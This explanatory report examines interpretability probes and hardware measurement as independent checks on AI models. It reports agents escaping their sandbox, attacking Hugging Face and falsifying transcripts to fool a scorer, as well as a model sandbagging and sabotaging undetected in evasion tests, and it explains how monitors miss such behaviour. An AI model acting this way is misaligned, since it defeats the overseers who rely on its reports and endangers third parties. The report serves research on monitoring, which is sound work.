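# Interpretability and hardware measurement as independent checks on AI models

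## What an independent check must provide

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers, auditors and regulators judge such a model mostly by reading text that the model itself produces. They read its answers, the commands it issues when it works as an agent (using tools without a person directing each step), and its chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model generates before it answers or acts.

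An independent check on a model is a measurement that does not rely on the model's own account and does not fail for the same reasons as that account. Interpretability researchers read a model's activations, the numbers the network computes at a given layer while it processes an input. Engineers can measure a chip's power draw, the time its operations take, and the values of its hardware counters. Whether activations or hardware readings can serve as an independent check depends on what they respond to and on who can tamper with them.

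### Why a model's own text is weak evidence

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model recognises the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model that adapts to the evaluator's apparent preferences can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it will be in real use. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking them.

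The chain of thought offers more, because a plan can appear there before the model acts, but it can also leave things out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's survey of this research, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When Anthropic then rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, they often wrote false justifications for them. The low mention rates probably overstate the problem, though. In later work that Exame also covers, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint were faithful by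 other measures.

A model's chain of thought is useful evidence even if it is weak. *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026) found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions in practical settings, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it may be fragile.

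The *Technical primer* (December 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, use a narrower definition, under which a system is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. They tracked the properties that make this possible in AISI's testing of models before release and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

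GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is the best-documented case. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. The passages in *Astra is hard to monitor* show that this measures how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes went unnoticed while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

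OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better alignment could explain the lower count, but to the extent that the flags rest on the written reasoning, so could a chain of thought that reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

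A model's architecture may also make its reasoning harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and let a model do more of its work before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until no human could read a model's reasoning steps.

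### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

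METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind roughly 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not query it. They could request datasets but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

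No one seems to have looked at activations either. For a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's own 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Henry attributes this partly to current tools, which struggle with long agentic episodes.

METR found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Every instance it found was a small, obvious trial. It searched for subtler or larger falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. It believes the true share is somewhat higher than 7%, because its automated search missed cases the team already knew about. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They showed little interest in altering their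 chain of thought.

The agents in this incident were fairly candid in their written reasoning, and much of METR's account depends on that reasoning. OpenAI has since tested its monitoring against the recorded activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the expanded system, whose first layer uses probes (small classifiers that read activations), raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. This was an easy test, because OpenAI built the monitor and already knew about the incident.

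Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran Sol. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had overstated the concern. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident it would have noticed one.

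OpenAI set the dates in scope for the investigation, supplied the data, attested that the transcripts were unredacted and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts and states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. To test whether the data was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators could check one point against an outside record. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on July 13, which matches the transcripts.

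### Integrity, validity and unshared errors

An independent check has to meet three requirements, and the incident put each of them under strain.

**Integrity** means that the party being checked cannot write or alter the reading. Both the model and its operator might want to do so. The model writes its own text, may be able to shape its own activations, and as an agent may reach the files that log its behaviour. The operator runs the hardware and the model, controls the software that takes most readings, and can choose which readings are shown to the verifier, meaning whoever checks the operator's or the model's claims. A company that monitors its own model for its own protection mainly has to worry about the model, while an outside auditor, a regulator or a foreign government also has to consider the operator. Protecting a reading from one does not necessarily protect it from the other.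 For example, an operator can still edit a log on its own machine even if no agent can reach it.

**Validity** means that a check's reading varies with what it is meant to measure. Making a check tamper-proof does not make it valid. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". At the level of meaning, the answer is false. One level down, the model has computed activations at every layer to produce that word. Below that, the chip has carried out the multiplications, additions and memory transfers that produce those activations. At the bottom, transistors have switched and drawn current from the power supply.

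A check can take measurements at any level of this chain, but each step down discards information about meaning. A current reading adds up the activity of billions of transistors, and the network does about the same amount of arithmetic to write "Sydney" as to write "Canberra". A falsehood might therefore leave a trace in the activations but no detectable trace in the current. However, a sensor outside the chip is harder for a model to reach than a text log. Measurements lower in the chain are probably harder for the model to tamper with but less valid as evidence of meaning. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly either property changes.

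Finally, a check must not share its errors with the evidence it checks. METR's analysis agents are the clearest example of this risk. Sol was a separate instance with a separate task, but any blind spot or sympathy in the model would have been present on both sides of the investigation. The arrangement is common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

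### When two checks miss together

The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Let the first check miss a fraction m1 of bad cases and the second a fraction m2. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and let r be the correlation between the two scores. By definition, r is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds m1·m2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(m1(1−m1)) and √(m2(1−m2)). Rearranged:

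P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·√( m1(1−m1) · m2(1−m2) )

If each check misses 10% of bad cases, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation r | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 0, the second check catches nine tenths of the cases that the first one misses. At r = 0.5, it catches fewer than half. A less accurate check can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it fails independently. A detector that misses 30% of bad cases but fails independently lowers the joint miss rate to 3%, compared with 5.5% for a detector that misses only 10% but is correlated at 0.5. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, makes the same argument for interpretability, saying that a signal adds value if it is "de-correlated", "even if it'll miss many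 things."

To estimate r, a tester must run both checks on cases known to be bad. When each check misses 10% of 200 such cases, the expected number missed by both is about 2 if the checks are independent, about 4 if r is 0.1, and about 11 if r is 0.5. A tester could tell 11 from 2, but 4 is hard to tell from 2. The estimate holds only for cases like those tested. A model or operator that knows both checks will look for cases that both miss, so an r measured on ordinary cases understates the danger.

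A check can become less reliable when it reads the account given by the model it is checking. In an AISI simulation, which Exame reports from an OpenAI system card, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and failed to flag 19% of them. When it also received the full chain of thought, it failed to flag 51%. Perhaps the reasoning supplied a plausible excuse that a related model accepted, and AISI warns that models of one family may share blind spots. But the system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, and the result seems at odds with the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reasoning text helps. AISI could not freely use an unrelated monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models.

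### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors output a number, such as an estimated probability that an answer is false, and someone must choose the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Researchers usually summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

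A detector might score three false answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four true ones at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing every false answer with every true one makes twelve pairs, and the false answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 0.35, the detector catches all three false answers but also flags one of the four true ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 25%. With the threshold at 0.85, the false-positive rate drops to zero, but the detector catches only one of the three false answers.

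False alarms outnumber real ones when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose an operator monitors a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, with a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A high AUROC does not rule out this problem. If 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at 1% catches no harmful cases.

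## How internal representations are measured

A language model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token it processes, and each layer adds an update computed from that vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 numbers. Researchers most often turn these activations into a detector's score with a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

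### Fitting a linear probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The basic procedure works for any property that people can label, including falsehood:

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activation vector h of every token at one layer. Kramár and colleagues use a layer near the middle.
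3. Find the weights w and offset b that bring sigmoid(w·h + b) closest to the labels. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. For a new text, compute w·h + b for every token, average the results, and apply the sigmoid.
5. Choose a threshold using held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the fitting. Harmless examples are enough if the aim is to cap the false-positive rate.

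Suppose each activation had only two numbers and each answer were one token long. Two true answers have the activations (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two false ones have (2, 0) and (3, 1). A fit with a mild penalty on large weights could give w = (2, −2) and b = −2. Then w·h + b is −2 for both true answers and +2 for both false ones, and the sigmoid turns these values into scores of 0.12 and 0.88.

A new answer has three tokens, with activations (1, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 1). The weighted sums are −2, 4 and 0. Their average is 0.67, and applying the sigmoid to it gives a score of 0.66. Applying the sigmoid to each token's sum first and then averaging gives only 0.53, because the sigmoid limits how much one extreme token can contribute.

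In a long text, averaging can hide a single high-scoring token. If the token at (3, 0) is averaged with 99 tokens at (1, 1), the score is 0.13, barely more than the 0.12 of a text without it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and one of their remedies uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. Probes still need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. The best ones matched a monitor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

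An operator who sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless cases needs at least 59 cases to be 95% sure that the true false-positive rate is at most 5%. The threshold is too low only if all n cases fall among the lower-scoring 95% of harmless cases, which has a probability of 0.95^n. That probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, the figure given in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). For a false-positive rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 cases.

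A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when the false-positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

### Reading activations without labels

A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. Unsupervised methods need no labelled examples, so they might reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

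A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It is based on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activation vector has entries, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at once. The autoencoder computes a strength for every dictionary item, z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc), where f sets most of the strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|z_j|, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many items. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 dictionary items for Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 items active at a time, depending on the setting.

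For each token, the output is a list of active items, called features, and their strengths. The features have no names, so someone has to read the passages that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common. With tens of thousands of features to label, researchers usually give this job to a language model, so the labels depend on another model's judgement.

The dictionary can also miss most of the features present in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, using some directions much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones.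 This is a drawback for safety monitoring, where the features of interest may well be rare.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead use a method that names each direction from the start. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They calculate how a tiny change to the activation at a given layer would shift the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. The matrix of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 prompts, which removes the peculiarities of any one context and gives one matrix J per layer. To read a new activation h, they compute J·h and apply the model's last step, which converts activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

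The method outputs a ranked list of words. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions. They find that about 25 word directions are typically active at a time, and that these account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

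The J-space leaves out most of what the model represents. Its vocabulary consists of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts relate. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens is useful for monitoring but do not claim it is sufficient, partly because misbehaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space.

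### Decodable, used and intended

People often conflate three claims when they report results from activations. A property is **decodable** if a classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the activations. It is **used** if the model's output depends on it. It is the **intended** property if the probe's score follows it rather than something correlated with it in the training data.

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, so even a claim of decodability needs more evidence than high accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this with a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones, fixed for each word, that a probe can only memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.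 A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence about the model. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

A model can also encode information that it doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained some models on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, and others on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

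To test whether a model uses a property, researchers edit the activation, run the rest of the model, and check whether its answer changes more than it does after an edit of the same size in a random direction. In the two-number example, the probe measures the activation along the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction from the activation (3, 0) leaves (1.5, 1.5) and lowers the probe's score for the token from 0.98 to 0.12. This drop does not show that the model uses the property, because the edit removed exactly what the probe measures.

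Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on the spider prompt by replacing the "spider" component of the activations with "ant" and leaving everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swap doesn't just edit some "8" already contained in the "spider" direction.

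Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, and could read the language's name from the activations regardless of the task. For a Spanish passage, they then replaced the representation of "Spanish" in the activations with that of "French". The model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Reading "Spanish" from the activations would not have been enough to tell which of these tasks relied on it.

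However, a model may use a property even if intervening on it doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, gives a simple example. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Disabling either component alone leaves the output unchanged, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. Large networks have many redundant paths like this.

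Interventions do little to show whether a probe detects the intended property. If most of the false statements in a training set contained the word "not", a probe could score well by detecting negation, and editing a negation direction would probably also change the model's answers. Researchers can test for this with examples that have the intended property without its likely stand-ins, or the stand-ins without the property. Kramár and colleagues, for example, included harmless security questions that closely resemble requests for an attack.

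Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of thought would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test for this, the experimenters made control probes by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The real probes therefore used more than position, although this control cannot rule out unsuspected confounds.

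### Dead salmons and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their software found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

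*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random numbers, so the network has learned nothing about sentiment. A simple probe on its activations could still tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, and some individual components correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. The paper acknowledges that correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe, however, detects a real difference between the reviews, because different words produce different activations even when the weights are random. Reviews that contain "dreadful" therefore remain distinguishable from those that contain "superb".

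The usual quality scores for sparse autoencoder features can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of open models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each feature. The explanations from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores did not reflect a difference between the two sets of features. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

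Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. These similar scores are slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than they appear, because one of the three randomised designs still allowed each direction to turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

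Causal analyses only partly protect against misleading explanations. Work cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that causal abstraction, a method that uses interventions to match a network to a simple algorithm, can also produce explanations for random networks. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on networks that lack the mechanism. To test a probe, the researcher randomises the model's weights B times, fits a new probe each time, and counts how many of these probes do at least as well as the original. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1). If the probes from 3 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the original, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

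Three experiments with B = 100 show how much this changes:

| Property probed | Compared with guessing or a majority baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Large effects | Only the middle layers are better, by a smaller margin |
| Coordinates of named places (Pythia-160m) | Better even before the first layer | The final layers are better |

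In the experiment on places, the randomised networks kept their learned embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer processes it. Those embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, so much of the apparent map inside the model was already present in its embeddings of the place names.

Other controls are narrower. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block has learned, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is fitting noise. Testing partly trained versions of the model can show when the property appears during training. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but any linear probe would fail that control, however good it was, because a probe refitted to the rotated activations performs as well as the original.

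To pass, a probe for falsehood would have to work better on the trained model than on nearly all of its randomised copies, and the effect size would be its margin over those copies rather than over chance. It would also have to beat probes fitted to shuffled labels and come with an estimate of how much the result varies between samples. A claim that the model uses the property would also require an intervention. These requirements don't take much compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some of the controls need no more compute than a single run of the model.

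The random-network control is especially important for an independent check. Suppose a falsehood probe is right 80% of the time on the trained model and 78% of the time on randomised copies. Nearly all of its accuracy comes from the words in the text. The probe might still be useful and take little compute, but it would probably miss many of the same cases as a monitor that reads the text.

Even a probe that passes its tests gives no access to information beyond the model's input. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* proves that an activation adds nothing for an observer who has the full input and can apply any rule to it, because that observer could run the network and compute the activation. Real monitors have limited time and skill, so a probe can help by making a property easier to read. Researchers can show that it helps only by comparing it with a text-based monitor on the same held-out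 cases.

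## Whether internal signals track factual error

A hallucination is a false or fabricated statement that a language model presents as fact. The error is semantic rather than computational, because the chip has carried out the specified computation. The model may have no better answer available, so a hallucination isn't necessarily a lie.

To detect hallucinations, researchers read either the model's activations, usually with a probe, or its output scores. At each step the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logit or probability of the chosen token is a rough measure of confidence that requires no extra computation, so a probe is worth training only if it detects hallucinations better.

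### Probes at the answer

Early detectors usually probed the last token of the response or of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probing the answer itself worked better. They tested base and "instruct" (trained to follow instructions) versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets that included trivia, maths and the sentiment of film reviews. They graded each answer and trained a linear probe to predict the grade from the activation at one token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal peaks at "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

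The answer probe also beat the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which was generally the strongest of the logit baselines:

| Model | Dataset | Lowest answer logit (AUROC) | Probe at the answer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
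| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model resolves pronouns. The probe does very well on this test, while the logits are of little use. On trivia with Llama, the probe improves on the logits by only 0.04.

In all these cases, the probe had trained on other examples from the same dataset. When Orgad and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUROCs were still above 0.5, but they rarely exceeded what the logits alone achieved. The scoring was also generous. It counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, treating a reversed signal as equally informative, but someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know that the signal had reversed. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded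 that models encode several task-specific notions of truth rather than a universal one.

*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) reports results for such probes on Llama-3-Instruct, covering every pairing of nine training sets with nine test sets. Averaging these results gives an AUROC of 0.86 when the training and test sets match and 0.61 when they don't. Swapping the training and test sets can change the score. A probe trained on TriviaQA scores 0.83 on maths, but one trained on maths scores only 0.58 on TriviaQA. An auditor who can't predict what users will ask should expect an AUROC closer to 0.61 than to 0.86.

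### Fabricated details in long answers

Most of these datasets have one short answer per question, but users often want several paragraphs, which may mix real and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated entities (names, dates and citations) as a model writes them. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out each entity, search the web for it, and mark whether the evidence supported it. They trained their main probes on about 25,000 responses from five models. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it.

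On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. The best uncertainty baseline, at 0.71, was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. The probe was not trained on medical questions or maths, but it scored 0.87 on medical questions, where no baseline exceeded 0.65, and 0.86 on maths, where semantic entropy scored 0.79. The probe's advantage was less consistent on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92, and on maths semantic entropy scored 0.85, roughly the same as the probe.

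These probes transferred better than Orgad and colleagues' probes, perhaps because they were trained on more varied data. When tested on short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

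The linear probe on the 70B model catches 65% of fabricated entities in long answers at a false-positive rate of 10%. In an answer with 45 real entities and 5 fabricated ones, it would on average flag about three of the fabricated entities and four or five of the real ones. Training the probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model's layers, raises the AUROC to 0.90 and the share caught to 72%. But the adapters change the model under examination. Obeso and colleagues were able to keep the change small by penalising it during training, which slightly reduced accuracy. They consider even their best probes too unreliable for production, because meaningfully reducing hallucinations currently means losing about half of the correct answers.

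A probe attached to one model also worked on text that another model had written, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. A verifier who has the text but not the operator's activations can therefore run the text through its own model and apply a probe there. The small drop also suggests that the probe mostly detects how any competent model represents the text, rather than internal traces of how a model wrote its own text. A monitor that reads the text might therefore miss many of the same errors. The probes did worse on text from larger models, probably because the smaller model had not learned some of the facts involved.

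### Spilled energy

A detector that needs no training can't overfit to one dataset. Minut and colleagues derive one from the logits, using the chain rule of probability. The chain rule writes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

Each factor is a ratio. The probability of token x_i, given the text before it, is the probability of the text up to and including x_i divided by the probability of the text before it. An energy-based model assigns every text x a number E(x), called its energy, and sets p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the same Z applies to texts of every length, it cancels in the ratio:

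−log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}) = E(x₁, …, x_i) − E(x₁, …, x_{i−1})

The softmax gives another expression for the same quantity. Writing θ_i(k) for the logit of token k at step i:

−log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}) = −θ_i(x_i) + log Σ_k exp θ_i(k)

Matching the terms, the energy of the text up to x_i is −θ_i(x_i), and the energy of the text before it is −log Σ_k exp θ_i(k). But at step i+1, the text up to x_i has become the text before the next token, so it gets a second energy, −log Σ_k exp θ_{i+1}(k). In principle the two should be equal. The spilled energy is the difference between them:

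ΔE_i = θ_i(x_i) − log Σ_k exp θ_{i+1}(k)

(The paper's symbolic definition has the opposite sign. This is the form in which it writes the logits, and the one that Minut and colleagues repeat in their conference slides.)

Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary picks "Rome" with a logit of 5, and its logits at the next step are 4, 3 and 1. The log of the summed exponentials of those three logits is 4.35, so the spilled energy is 5 − 4.35 = 0.65.

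The word "energy" is borrowed from physics. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already reinterpreted ordinary classifiers as energy-based models in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Spilled energy is a function of logits and is unrelated to the electricity a chip uses.

The derivation doesn't show that a large spill means a false answer, so only experiments can establish a link between the two. Adding 10 to all three logits at the next step would change the spilled energy from 0.65 to −9.35 without changing any probability or the model's behaviour. Training on next-token prediction doesn't constrain this offset, so the two energies need not agree, even in a model that is always right. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a related detector, states that logits aren't strictly energies and resemble them only because of how networks are initialised and regularised.

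In their first experiment, Minut and colleagues gave models sums of 13-digit numbers with correct or incorrect answers. Spilled energy separated the two better than the logits did, even when the incorrect answers were off by no more than 10. However, the researchers had inserted the errors at random, and a model may well react differently to an inserted error than to its own mistake.

The second experiment used the models' own errors on nine datasets. For Mistral-Instruct, the average AUROC was 0.77 for spilled energy, 0.66 for trained probes and 0.63 for logit confidence. The probe figure averages over probes trained on each of the nine datasets, so it mostly measures how well probes transfer to other datasets. The comparison is fair for someone without labels for the task at hand, but probes do much better on data like their training data. On Llama-3-Instruct, spilled energy averaged 0.73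 and the transferred probes 0.64, while probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.86. Spilled energy beat these matched probes on four of the nine datasets, all of them factual questions. On film reviews, it scored 0.48 and the matched probe 0.96.

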